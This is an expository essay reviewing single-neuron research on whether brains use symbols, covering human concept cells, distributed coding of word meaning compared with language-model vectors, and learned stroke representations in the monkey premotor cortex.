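A symbol has to stay the same when the context changes. Many hippocampal neurons in rats don't meet this requirement, because their activity changes with the rat's surroundings or task. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether the activity of human neurons also changes with context. For each session they chose two people or places that had activated different neurons, and wrote two stories about each. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu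 Falls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan, who likes the narrator's shirt. The other story about Chan has a different time, place and ending. Patients learned the four stories and then retold them from memory.

Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one person or place than to the other, and 32 of these (97%) responded similarly in both stories. The researchers could follow 22 of the 33 while patients retold the stories, and 16 still responded more for their preferred person or place. Their firing increased before the patient said the name. None of the 22 responded differently to the two stories.

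A failure to find a difference may only mean there were too few data, so the researchers also tested whether the responses were equivalent, and in at least 95% of cases they were. A decoder that used all the neurons in a session identified the person or place 84% of the time, but did no better than chance at identifying which story the patient was seeing (46%, where chance was 50%).

The patients could tell the stories apart, so their brains must have stored the difference. They might have stored it in other regions or in the strengths of connections. It might also be in the combination of active cells, if one group of neurons stands for Jackie Chan and another for the waterfall. The study shows only that neurons that respond to a person do not usually change their response with the story.

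Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, looked for neurons that represent the context itself. Sixteen patients saw a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", followed by two pictures, and decided which picture better answered it. Each session used five questions and four pictures. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded differently to different pictures and 200 to different questions. One neuron fired for the picture of a biscuit whatever the question. Another fired during any picture if the question had been "Older?".

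Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations, such as a picture of a train after a question about which image was brighter. Representing questions and pictures separately saves neurons. Five questions and four pictures take nine groups of neurons, whereas a separate group for each combination would take 20. With 100 questions and 10,000 pictures, the numbers would be 10,100 and 1,000,000.

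Most neurons encoded pictures and questions separately, and decoders trained on responses to questions also worked across different pictures. But about 12% of the neurons that distinguished pictures (21% in the hippocampus) also responded differently depending on the question. These neurons seem to depend on context more than those that Rey and colleagues studied, perhaps because each question required patients to use the pictures in a different way.

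Picture neurons and question neurons fired together while the patient viewed a picture, which could link the picture to the question. After repeated pairings of pictures and questions, the firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. Bausch and colleagues suggest that changes in the connections between the two groups may help people remember items together with their contexts.

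Pronouns are a harder test, because "she" can refer to a different person in every sentence. Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024), in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, recorded from patients while they read. Neurons that preferred a particular noun became active again when a later pronoun referred to it. The dataset contains 307 units from 49 sessions. Each reading task used three characters, two of one sex and one of the other, so the researchers could compare pronouns that referred to a neuron's preferred character with those that referred to someone else.

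A pronoun resembles a variable because its value depends on what came before. The result shows that the brain assigns this value by reactivating neurons for the person the pronoun refers to. This is evidence that concept cells take part in understanding language, although recordings from people listening to stories suggest that the brain represents word meanings in general with a more distributed code.

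### From faces to people

Neurons in the face areas represent measurable features, while many concept cells represent a person regardless of how the picture looks. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues looked for an intermediate step in the amygdala and hippocampus. They showed patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and found 155 neurons that responded more to particular people. Of these, 53 preferred one person and 102 preferred several, about two and a half on average.

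The researchers then used an artificial face-recognition network to place the photographs on a map, with similar faces close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons that preferred several people, the preferred people were all in the same part of the map. The neurons also responded to new faces from that part of the map, whether or not the patient knew the person.

A region-tuned neuron responds to faces that are close together in face space, such as those with similar skin tone and eye shape. This tuning is more selective than axis tuning, in which firing keeps rising along an axis, but it still depends on appearance. Cao and colleagues suggest that these neurons are a step between coding features and coding identities. This is plausible, but the recordings don't show that concept cells get their input from them. The test for identity neurons was also lenient, since about 79 of the 1,577 neurons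 analysed could have passed its first stage by chance.

The other neurons that preferred several people might group them by association, as some neurons do for Bill and Hillary Clinton. Researchers had earlier recorded a neuron that fired for both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*. But when Cao and colleagues sorted 62 of their neurons by appearance and association, 16 grouped people by appearance alone, six by association alone and 21 by both. The remaining 19 fitted neither pattern. Some of these may be polysemantic neurons whose preferred people have nothing in common.

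### How concept cells form

Nobody is born knowing who Jennifer Aniston is, so at least the link between a concept cell and its subject must come from experience. In the 2009 study of spoken names, some neurons responded to the researchers, whom the patients had met only a day or two before. The science writer Carl Zimmer points out in *the legend of grandmother cells continues* (2009) that these responses must have developed quickly.

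A group at UniDistance Suisse is trying to record concept cells as they form. In *The Emergence of Concept Cells in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, patients learn over several sessions to sort cartoon monsters into two families, and then sort monsters they have not seen before. The families are invented, so the patients cannot have had neurons for them beforehand. Preliminary results suggest that some neurons begin to distinguish the families early in learning.

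These findings do not rule out an inborn contribution. The hippocampus might have neurons from birth that can come to represent any new person or thing, just as the fly's compass can align to any scene.

### The argument over grandmother cells

Science writers soon asked whether these neurons were grandmother cells, as *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) that such findings are compatible with local codes. His argument depends on distinguishing what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In McClelland and Rumelhart's well-known model of reading, each word has its own unit. The word "blur" strongly activates its own unit and weakly activates the unit for "blue", because the two words share letters, but the second unit still stands only for "blue". Similarly, the neuron that fired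 weakly for Whoopi Goldberg might stand only for Oprah Winfrey.

Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), replied that Bowers never explained how to tell what a neuron codes for. Without an independent test, a defender of local codes can dismiss a neuron's response to anything else as a side effect. They also pointed out that researchers can never show that a neuron responds to only one thing, because they would have to test it on everything.

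They then asked what counts as one thing for a neuron to represent. Bowers presumably recognised a slice of toast at breakfast one morning, but he had never seen that slice before, so he could not already have had a neuron for it. A neuron for toast in general would not distinguish white from brown or buttered from dry, and adding neurons for these varieties would still leave finer distinctions without any. If recognising a new slice depends on neurons for many earlier slices, the code is distributed. This is a strong argument against the claim that the brain uses only local codes, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that it has dedicated neurons for a few hundred familiar people and places.

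Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 things that activate a neuron might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that Waydo's estimate counts distinct items. If each neuron responded to only one item, and that item made up at least 0.2% of the total, a person could know at most 1 / 0.002 = 500 things. That is far too few for everything a person can recognise, but about right for the smaller set of recent or familiar things that Waydo and colleagues mention. The reply therefore depends on whether the neurons represent everything a person can recognise or only this smaller set.

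In their 2005 paper, Quian Quiroga and colleagues described the code as sparse and explicit, meaning that a few neurons are enough to identify the subject of a picture. They rejected a code in which recognition requires a very large population of neurons to be active. But they did not claim that a neuron codes for one thing only, because some units responded to two subjects, the patients saw a tiny share of all possible pictures, and finding a neuron's preferred subject so quickly suggests that it has others.

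In a very sparse distributed code, a few neurons could be enough to identify an item. Suppose each neuron responds to 54 random items out of 10,000. If one neuron fires, 54 items are possible. If a second neuron with its own random set also fires, the expected number of wrong items that fit both is 10,000 × 0.0054², or about 0.3. Two neurons are therefore usually enough to identify the item. In practice it might take more, because related items such as Luke Skywalker and Yoda tend to share neurons.

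The code may be less sparse for categories than for individuals. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) analysed 721 neurons and found that information about five visual categories was spread over much of the recorded population. A neuron can be highly selective for individuals and still contribute to a distributed code for categories.

### Whether concept cells make the brain symbolic

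The strongest claim for concept cells comes from Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*. Roy's argument has four steps:

1. In a local code, the activity of a single unit has a meaning on its own. In a distributed code, it has a meaning only in combination with other units.
2. Recordings show that single neurons, including concept cells, have meanings that researchers can interpret.
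3. The brain therefore uses local codes.
4. A unit with its own meaning is a symbol, so the brain is a symbolic system.

The third step does not follow, because activity can be informative without standing for one thing. If a neuron fires for 54 items out of 10,000, its firing rules out the other 9,946 but does not identify which of the 54 is present. Roy also argues that only dense codes, in which many neurons are active for each item, are truly distributed, and that sparse codes are therefore not evidence for distributed representation. But Plaut and McClelland, who are among the main defenders of distributed codes, say they make no assumption about how many units are active.

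The fourth step would fail even if every concept cell responded to one person and nothing else, because being able to read a meaning from one unit doesn't show that the system has a structure it can use. The reading model that Bowers discussed has a unit for each word, and Roy cites it as a classic example of a local code. But it is a connectionist network, and it can't combine its words into sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn's imaginary network, with its labelled nodes, had the same limitation.

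Concept cells do well on two of the three tests for symbols. They are invariant, since some respond to photographs, drawings and names. They are also largely categorical, since their firing does not distinguish pictures of the same person, although responses to unseen pictures show that they are not simply on or off. The evidence for recombination, the third test, is incomplete. The same neurons respond to a person in different stories, to a picture after different questions, and to both a noun and its pronoun. They are therefore reusable parts, which is more than Roy's argument requires and more than has been shown for the face areas.

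Concept cells that respond the same way regardless of context can be reused, but they leave the binding problem unsolved because reuse does not explain how the brain combines concepts by rule. In Bausch's task, patients had to remember which picture came first, yet decoders trained on one position could identify pictures in the other. The picture neurons therefore represented what the patient saw in much the same way in both positions, and something else had to represent the order.

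Concept cells may also matter more for memory than for thought in general. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides usually still perceive pictures normally. To show that concept cells work as symbols, researchers would need to find neural activity that assigns them to roles, and show that changing this activity changes the patient's understanding of who did what to whom.

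## Word meaning in human neurons: a distributed code

Concept-cell experiments mostly use pictures of a few dozen people and places that the patient knows well. Ordinary speech draws on tens of thousands of words, spoken at two or three a second. To study how neurons represent the meanings of these words, researchers record from patients listening to stories and compare the recordings with the internal numbers of a language model, an artificial network trained to predict words in text.

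### Comparing neural activity with word vectors

Inside a language model, each word is a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors is a rough measure of how much the meanings differ. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers and that an electrode picked up three neurons:

| Word | Vector | Pulses from the three neurons |
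|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | 5, 1, 2 |
| cat | (2, 2) | 4, 2, 2 |
| tax | (−1, −2) | 1, 4, 3 |

The distance between "dog" and "cat" is 1.0 for their vectors and 1.4 for their neural patterns. For "dog" and "tax" the distances are 4.2 and 5.1, and for "cat" and "tax" they are 5.0 and 3.7. The two sets of distances correlate at 0.85, so the neural patterns preserve most of the relations among the meanings. Comparing distances in this way tests for an analogue code. Researchers also fit encoding models, which predict a neuron's firing from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.

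Franch and colleagues (2026) used word vectors in this way to study the hippocampus of ten patients who listened to recorded stories. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that the neurons' responses reflected the meanings of words even after the researchers removed the effects of sound and grammar, and that a whole group of neurons responded to each word.

Vectors that depend on context matched the neural activity better than fixed vectors, according to the University of Oxford's summary of a talk on this work, *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*. Some older models, such as Word2Vec, give "bank" the same vector in every sentence, while BERT gives it one vector near "river" and another near "loan". Words with several meanings also produced a wider range of responses. Some words with very similar meanings had neural patterns that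 differed more than expected, which may keep them from being confused in memory. If so, the distance between neural patterns is an analogue of the difference in meaning, except when the meanings are very similar.

Context also affects neurons outside the hippocampus. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports that neurons in the left prefrontal cortex responded to particular word meanings and that their responses depended on the sentence.

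### Neurons that respond to unrelated words

*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes a larger study from the same group. Fifteen patients listened to six stories from a radio programme (7,346 words in 47 minutes) while the researchers recorded 498 neurons in the hippocampus. The researchers analysed only the nouns and represented each one with 100 numbers derived from the language model GPT-2.

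Distances between neural patterns matched distances between meanings, and the match improved as the researchers included more neurons. This is expected of a distributed code, in which each neuron carries a little information about many words.

The researchers then looked at which words excited the neurons most. They found 13 patterns of tuning, or "modules", in the population and measured how far apart in meaning each module's top words were. The words were closer together than randomly chosen words in only one module. They were about as far apart as random words in eight modules, and further apart in four. The categories in this analysis were broad enough to include groups like "things related to Christmas", so the result can't be explained just by modules combining thematically related words, such as Santa Claus and reindeer.

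Individual neurons gave a similar result. The researchers used each neuron's encoding model to predict its response to 50,000 nouns, then selected the 10 to 100 nouns with the strongest predicted responses. For many neurons, these nouns were further apart in meaning than random nouns. The patients had heard only a small fraction of the 50,000, so this is more direct evidence about the fitted models than about the neurons.

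An encoding model of this kind gives each neuron an axis, as in the code for faces, so dissimilar words can produce the same predicted firing rate. A neuron might therefore respond to seemingly unrelated words because they share one abstract property, rather than because the neuron encodes several separate meanings. But words at the same end of an axis should be slightly closer together than random words, so this does not explain why many neurons' preferred words were further apart than random ones.

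The researchers also simulated populations of concept cells, each of which responded to between 0.2% and 1% of items, the range Waydo and colleagues had estimated. In these populations, distances between neural patterns were almost uncorrelated with distances between meanings. The real neurons were much less selective than the simulated ones. On a scale where 1 means firing for a single word and 0 means firing equally for all words, they averaged 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so some were far more selective than others.

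That last result counts only against concept cells like the simulated ones, where a cell that fires for "dog" is no more likely to fire for "cat" than for "tax". A population of such cells cannot reflect similarity in meaning, however large it is. Real concept cells often respond to related things, such as Luke Skywalker and Yoda, so a simulation that included such links might have matched the data better.

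### Superposition

Yan and Hayden argue that polysemantic neurons help the hippocampus represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Each feature has a direction in the space of population activity, and the directions don't have to be at right angles.

Take two neurons and three features, and write each feature as a change from the neurons' usual firing rates:

dog = (1, 0), tax = (−0.5, 0.87), spoon = (−0.5, −0.87).

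To test for a feature, a later circuit multiplies the two changes by that feature's numbers and adds the products. If only "dog" is present, the results are 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for each of the others, so a threshold at zero correctly detects only "dog". "Dog" and "tax" together produce (0.5, 0.87), and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same threshold correctly detects both. But if all three features are present, the changes cancel to (0, 0) and the circuit detects nothing. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. Yan and Hayden point out that language meets this condition, because most concepts rarely occur together.

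*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons represent "dog" as (1, 1) and "tax" as (1, −1), the first neuron fires for both, but there are only two features for two neurons, and the features do not interfere.

The hippocampus may also not need superposition to represent single words. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so each of 30,000 kinds of object could have more than 30,000 dedicated neurons. Neurons would be scarce only if the brain also had to represent a huge number of combinations, such as each word in each context. The recordings also show what excites a neuron but not what its firing contributes to later processing, and the two can differ. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons in language models fire for unrelated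 inputs, but that they contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

### Tuning that changes with the story

In all 15 patients, the neurons' tuning differed more between two stories than between random halves of the same story. The difference did not grow with the time between stories, so slow drift in the recordings does not explain it.

However, relations among words were partly preserved from one story to another. For nouns that occurred in two stories, the distances between their neural patterns in one story correlated with those in the other at 0.21 on average, compared with about zero for mismatched words. The correlation is weak, perhaps partly because many nouns occurred only a few times.

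The relations between words can stay the same even when the tuning of the neurons changes. For example, if two neurons swapped roles between stories, each one's tuning would be completely different, but the distance between any two words would stay the same. However, a later circuit with fixed connections to those neurons would misread the second story. Preserved distances are therefore not enough to make a pattern a reusable symbol, because the rest of the brain would also need some way to recognise "dog" in its new form.

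*Attention is all you need (in the brain)* proposes a simpler relation between the forms. In recordings from people listening to podcasts, the hippocampal response to a word matched a weighted sum of that word's context-free vector and the vectors of the words that gave it context. For example, if "bank" is (2, 2), "river" is (0, 4) and "money" is (4, 0), and the weights are 0.75 for the word itself and 0.25 for its context, then "bank" becomes (1.5, 2.5) near "river" and (2.5, 1.5) near "money". Both sums include (1.5, 1.5), which is three-quarters of the original vector for "bank". This is close to Smolensky's view of coffee, except that the word keeps a constant part, which could support inference.

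### Two languages and the speaking brain

If a hippocampal cell stands for a concept, it should respond to that concept's name in any language the person understands. Yan, Chavez and colleagues tested a small group of people who spoke English and Spanish well, in a study published in *Cell* in 2026. An early version, *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, reports possible "translation neurons", whose responses to equivalent words such as "earth" and "tierra" were correlated. But single neurons generally responded differently in the two languages, while the relations among words in the activity of the neurons as a population stayed the same. In Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, Yan concludes that the brain "does not appear to rely on one-to-one translation cells".

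Neurons in the frontotemporal cortex, a region involved in producing speech, seem to be more specialised. *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (US National Institutes of Health, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Cai and colleagues recorded neurons in eight patients during natural conversation. Some neurons reflected the meanings and roles of words, and others reflected how phrases were grouped into sentences. Ji (2026), in a Chinese news report on the study, writes that it covered 579 neurons and nearly 2,000 sentences, and that about 9.2% of the neurons responded to part of speech. Very few neurons carried information about both grammar and meaning. The neurons were highly active a second before the patient spoke, and their activity reflected up to five of the preceding words.

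This separation fits symbolic theories better than the hippocampal results do, because rules about nouns or verbs require grammatical categories that are independent of meaning. But meaning and context were still easiest to decode from many neurons together.

### Language under anaesthesia

A neural code for meaning may not be a sign of conscious perception, even though concept cells usually respond more strongly when a person recognises a picture. Katlowitz, Cole and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this in *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*. They recorded from patients under general anaesthesia during epilepsy surgery. After removing the outer part of the temporal lobe, the surgeons paused for 30 minutes while the researchers inserted a probe with many recording sites into the hippocampus and played podcasts or tones.

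An earlier version of the study, *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues, 2025), gives results for 195 units from two patients who heard podcasts. Almost all the units (193) responded differently to different categories of word, and a typical unit distinguished three of 12 categories from the rest. A decoder classified words as belonging or not belonging to a particular category with about 60% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When the researchers counted each word only once, the correlation between predicted and actual firing rates was 0.17. The activity also carried some information about words the patient had not yet heard.

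The final version added two more patients who heard podcasts under anaesthesia and a comparison group of ten people who heard the same podcasts while awake. The awake group's responses were similar to those recorded under anaesthesia.

The journal's referees pointed out that the effects were small, and one suggested that hidden regularities in speech might contribute to them. If people tend to pause longer after nouns than after verbs, for example, a decoder could tell the two apart without any information about their meaning. The comparison with awake listeners does not remove this worry, since they would hear the same pauses. Another referee was suspicious of the claim that upcoming words were easier to predict from anaesthetised brains than from awake ones. The referees nevertheless accepted the final version.

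If the findings are right, decoding a word's category from the hippocampus does not show that the person consciously heard the word. This is a problem for the suggestion in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* that researchers might gauge how conscious a patient is by decoding what the brain is processing. Other signals may be more useful. Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025) note in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* that propofol, the anaesthetic in Katlowitz's study, suppresses responses to violations of a long-term pattern in sounds even at doses too low to make people unconscious. Technology Networks' *Unconscious brains can still process language* cautions that the podcast results come from one anaesthetic and one brain region, and may not apply to sleep or coma.

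Concept cell activity is not a reliable sign of consciousness either. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that after patients learned a story, neurons for the people and things in it became active again during slow-wave sleep.

It is unclear whether the rest of the brain uses the information that a decoder finds under anaesthesia, so this information may not be a representation in the strict sense. The same question applies when people are awake. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides. He still did about as well as other people on tests of word meaning and general knowledge. The hippocampal code may therefore help people remember a story more than it helps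 them understand the words.

### Why concept cells look different

The two lines of research conflict most over whether context changes a neuron's response. Rey and colleagues found that 32 of 33 neurons responded similarly to a person or place in two stories, while Yan and Hayden report that tuning changed between stories in every patient.

The two groups' results may differ partly because they selected neurons differently. Rey's group chose two subjects that had already activated neurons, then tested only neurons that preferred one of them. Yan's group analysed all 498 of its neurons. If each familiar item activates 0.54% of neurons, only about three of the 498 would respond to any given item, or about one neuron for every five or six patients. Yan's group could easily have missed a few stable concept cells, and the units that Rey's group set aside could include many polysemantic neurons.

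Selection can't settle what else a concept cell responds to. Waydo's estimates imply that a typical concept cell responds to dozens of things, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether those things are related. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that they are, through the patient's own experience. They report a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, their star. A language model isn't trained on a patient's private memories, so its word distances would miss the link between the patient's aunt and the café where they meet. This could explain why many modules looked random, but it is a poor explanation for the modules whose words were further apart than random ones, because personal associations should bring words together or make no difference.

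The items also differ, since most of the best-known concept cells respond to individual people, while the stories consisted mainly of common words. A brain might have dedicated cells for a few hundred familiar people and places but represent words like "hand" with a distributed code. Running speech could matter too. In Yan's study, a new word arrived about every 0.4 seconds, and a hippocampal response that lasts longer than that would overlap with the next word and make the neuron look less selective. However, concept cells stayed selective in Rey's stories, and Dijksterhuis and colleagues found that pronouns reactivate them during reading.

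The method of analysis can also make a code look sparser or denser. A hypothetical neuron normally fires twice a second, with a standard deviation of 1. Of 100 items, one makes it fire 12 times a second, 49 make it fire three times, and 50 have no effect. Only one item would pass the usual threshold for concept cells, five standard deviations above the normal rate. An encoding model with enough data would show that half the items affect its firing. On the scale where 1 means complete selectivity, the neuron scores 0.15 using raw firing rates and 0.77 after its normal rate is subtracted.

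Yan's group tested for one such bias by repeating the analysis with a method that favours sparse answers, and the results held. Simulated concept cells also kept their narrow peaks in the encoding analysis, so the analysis can detect high selectivity. These checks make it unlikely that the broad tuning is a product of the analysis. They do not show that the weak responses are as important to the brain as the strong ones.

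*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* partly reconciles concept cells with a distributed code. The researchers analysed each neuron's firing in real time and chose new stimuli by how similar they were in meaning to those that had already caused a response. Concept cells responded less to stimuli that were further in meaning from their preferred item, with the steepest decline in the hippocampus. Continuous word vectors also described the population's activity better than categories did. Concept cells therefore seem to be graded, as a distributed code for meaning predicts, but a cell whose response declines smoothly from a single peak is not polysemantic. Yan and Hayden suggest that both kinds of tuning belong to a continuum, with isolated items favouring dedicated neurons and natural speech favouring polysemantic ones. That is plausible, although nobody has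 yet shown the same cell moving from one kind to the other.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test this by following the same neurons through both kinds of experiment. They would first find each neuron's preferred item and its close neighbours with pictures, adjusting the choice as they went, and ask patients which people, places and things they personally associate with it. They would then fit an encoding model to one set of stories and write two new stories containing four kinds of word:

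| Word in the new stories | Expected response of a concept cell | Expected response of a polysemantic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred item | Strong in both stories | May differ between stories |
| Words close in meaning | Weaker as meaning becomes more distant | Weaker as meaning becomes more distant |
| Things linked only by the patient's memories | Often present | No more often than for random words |
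| Unrelated words that the encoding model selects | Absent | Present |

The unrelated words matter most, because they test a prediction about words not used to build the model. Using 30 such words 20 times each per story would give 1,200 occurrences to analyse across the two stories. If these made up a tenth of all the words, the stories would last about 77 minutes in total at the speed of those in Yan's study, and patients could hear them over several sessions. The researchers should also include neurons that responded to none of the pictures. Otherwise they would again be studying only the cells that looked like concept cells at the start.

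## Action symbols in the monkey's premotor cortex

The studies of concept cells and word meaning each tested only some of the properties of symbols. In a study of monkeys that draw, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Tian and colleagues looked for invariance, categorical structure and recombination in the same population of neurons. The symbols they looked for represent actions, in this case finger strokes on a touchscreen.

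### Two monkeys with different handwriting

Two macaques learned to trace line figures. A monkey started each trial by holding a finger on a button at the bottom of the screen. A figure appeared, and the monkey had to keep the finger still until a tone sounded, usually one to two seconds later. It then drew, leaving a black trail, and pressed another button when it had finished. It earned more juice if the trail closely matched the figure.

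The two monkeys first practised drawing simple shapes, such as circles, arcs and L-shapes, with one stroke each. The researchers did not teach them where to start a stroke or which direction to draw it. Each monkey settled on its own way of drawing each shape, so the researchers could recognise its strokes in its later drawings.

### Three tests of behaviour

The researchers tested for invariance by placing the shapes up to 9.6 centimetres apart and varying their size by a factor of two or more. Earlier studies had found that changes this large substantially alter arm muscle activity. Both monkeys still kept to the same path wherever the shape appeared and whatever its size. If they had memorised separate movements for each picture, they should have struggled, and if they had been saving effort, they should have started each shape at the nearest point.

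To test for categories, the researchers made series of pictures that changed gradually from one practised shape to another, for example from a U to a circle as the gap at the top closed. They scored each drawing as

d₁ / (d₁ + d₂),

where d₁ is its average distance from the monkey's usual strokes for the first shape, and d₂ is its average distance from those for the second. A drawing at a distance of 0.2 from the U strokes and 0.6 from the circle strokes scores 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so it is more like a U. The pictures themselves changed in even steps on this scale, but the drawings switched sharply from one stroke to the other. When a picture was near the boundary, a monkey drew it sometimes as a U and sometimes as a circle. If the monkeys had simply traced the lines, their drawings would have changed as gradually as the pictures.

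To test for recombination, the researchers joined two to six simple shapes into figures that looked like unfamiliar letters. A stroke counted as a match if it was about as close to one of the monkey's practised strokes as the monkey's repetitions of that stroke usually were. On a monkey's first attempt at a new figure, more than 74% of its strokes matched its own set, and fewer than 21% matched the other monkey's set. The researchers also made artificial strokes by joining the first half of one practised stroke to the second half of another from the same monkey. Fewer than 43% of the monkey's strokes matched these, so the monkeys were reusing whole strokes and not just pieces of them.

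However, training had encouraged the monkeys to divide figures into parts. When they practised joined figures, their reward depended partly on whether the number and position of their strokes fitted the component shapes. The researchers dropped this rule for new figures, and it had never specified the path of a stroke. The rule may explain why the monkeys used several strokes, but not why each monkey used its own set of strokes.

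### Recording from eight areas

Tian and colleagues implanted 16 arrays of 32 electrodes in each monkey's right frontal cortex, which controls the left hand that both monkeys drew with. The arrays covered eight areas: the primary motor cortex, which sends commands for movement; the dorsal and ventral premotor areas, which help plan movement; the supplementary motor area and the pre-supplementary motor area (preSMA), which help put movements in sequence; two prefrontal areas; and the frontal pole. They recorded an average of about 48 units per area.

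The researchers compared population activity using a "neural distance", the average distance between trials of two different kinds minus the average distance between trials of the same kind. Suppose trials with a circle differ from trials with an L by 10 units on average, while circle trials differ from one another by 4 and L trials by 6. The neural distance is then 10 − (4 + 6)/2 = 5. Without the subtraction, an area with noisy neurons would seem to distinguish strokes even if it did not. The researchers then rescaled the results to compare areas.

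If an area represents strokes regardless of place, its activity should differ a lot between different strokes in the same place, and only a little between the same stroke in different places. The ventral premotor cortex was the only area with this pattern while the monkeys were planning. A decoder trained on its activity for strokes in one place could also identify strokes in other places. The ventral premotor cortex passed the same test for size.

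For the other two properties, the researchers looked at ambiguous pictures and at strokes within larger figures:

| Comparison | Ventral premotor cortex | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Same stroke in different places | Similar activity | In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, activity depended on the place and hardly on the stroke |
| Same ambiguous picture, different strokes | Activity depended on the stroke the monkey was about to draw | The difference was smaller in all seven |
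| Same stroke alone and in a larger figure | Similar activity | In the preSMA, activity differed between the two tasks |

When the monkeys saw ambiguous pictures, activity in the ventral premotor cortex moved towards one of two patterns, but more slowly than with clear pictures, and the monkeys took longer to start drawing. Tian and colleagues suggest that the patterns for different strokes compete until one wins. This resembles the fly's compass, where only one bump of activity survives, but that bump can settle at any heading.

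The researchers at first compared single shapes with only the opening stroke of each larger figure. The result also held for later strokes, once they had subtracted the effect of the monkey's initial reach towards the picture. But they included only strokes that closely matched a practised one, so the comparison does not cover activity during the other strokes.

*Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems* (Schenkman, 2026) quotes Charlie Wilson of the French research institute INSERM, who found it "striking" how specific the activity was to the ventral premotor cortex. Earlier studies had mostly found abstract rules in the prefrontal cortex. Tian and colleagues point out that animals in those studies usually reported a choice with a simple movement, whereas drawing requires skilled ones. The ventral premotor cortex is also well placed for this task because it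 connects to both the motor cortex and the prefrontal cortex and receives information about shapes and their positions.

### The shape in view and the movement itself

While a monkey was planning, activity in its ventral premotor cortex reflected the shape it would draw first, not the one it was looking at. The researchers tested this because the area contains neurons that respond to what an animal sees. They showed the monkeys pictures of several separate shapes, which could be drawn in any order, and tracked their eyes. A monkey often looked at one shape when it was about to draw another. In these cases, a decoder trained on single shapes consistently indicated the shape the monkey drew first. The analysis included 883 such glances from one monkey and 446 from the other.

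Ongoing finger movement cannot explain the activity during planning, because the finger was still and the activity was present more than a second before drawing began. The researchers also tried to predict neural activity during drawing from a weighted sum of the finger's horizontal and vertical velocities. They fitted the weights to all of a monkey's strokes but one and tested them on the remaining stroke. The predictions had some success in the primary motor cortex but failed in the ventral premotor cortex.

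These controls make it unlikely that the neurons simply signalled the shape in view or the finger's velocity, but the neurons might still use an analogue code for the planned path. Both monkeys kept to the same path when a shape changed in size or position, so a code for the path's shape would pass the invariance test. Their drawings also switched abruptly from one stroke to another, so activity that mirrored the planned path would switch abruptly too. The velocity test does not rule this out because it covered only activity during drawing and only one simple kind of code.

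A stricter test would use the small differences between a monkey's repetitions of the same stroke. If the planning activity works as a symbol for "circle", it should stay much the same whether the circle turns out slightly flatter or rounder, but if it is an analogue of the path, it should change with the shape drawn. The activity could also be both, as Roman numerals are, with a separate pattern for each stroke and more similar patterns for more similar strokes.

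A review of an early version of the study on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, raised a different concern, that the analysis could have hidden information about place and size. Before measuring neural distances, the researchers reduced the activity to a few dimensions, and the published methods confirm that for the test of invariance they chose dimensions that captured differences between strokes. This choice probably does not explain the main result, because the researchers treated every area in the same way and still found strong information about place in the prefrontal cortex. In a separate analysis without this step, activity in the ventral premotor cortex also grouped by stroke, largely regardless of place. But the ventral premotor cortex may carry more information about place than the main analysis suggests.

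### Learned symbols in a distributed code

The experiment found symbol-like activity across a population of neurons, rather than a separate neuron for each stroke. One neuron did fire most for a rotated L wherever it appeared, but the three tests used the joint activity of all the units recorded in an area. The results support the view that a representation can be both symbolic and distributed.

The strokes were also learned. The two monkeys practised the same shapes but developed different strokes, and the activity in each monkey's brain corresponded to its own strokes. The same region represented the strokes in both animals, so its role might still be inborn. But the monkeys were seven and nine years old and had gone through the same training, so the experiment can't show whether the region had this role from birth.

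It is also unclear how long the code for a stroke stays the same. In *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) recorded 433 neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques that were grasping objects or watching someone else do so. Information about the type of grasp was spread across many neurons, and the code changed as the action progressed, so a decoder that worked in one phase did poorly in others. Tian and colleagues compared strokes at the same stage of each task, so their results show that a stroke's pattern recurs at that stage in a new figure, but not that one pattern represents the stroke from planning to completion.

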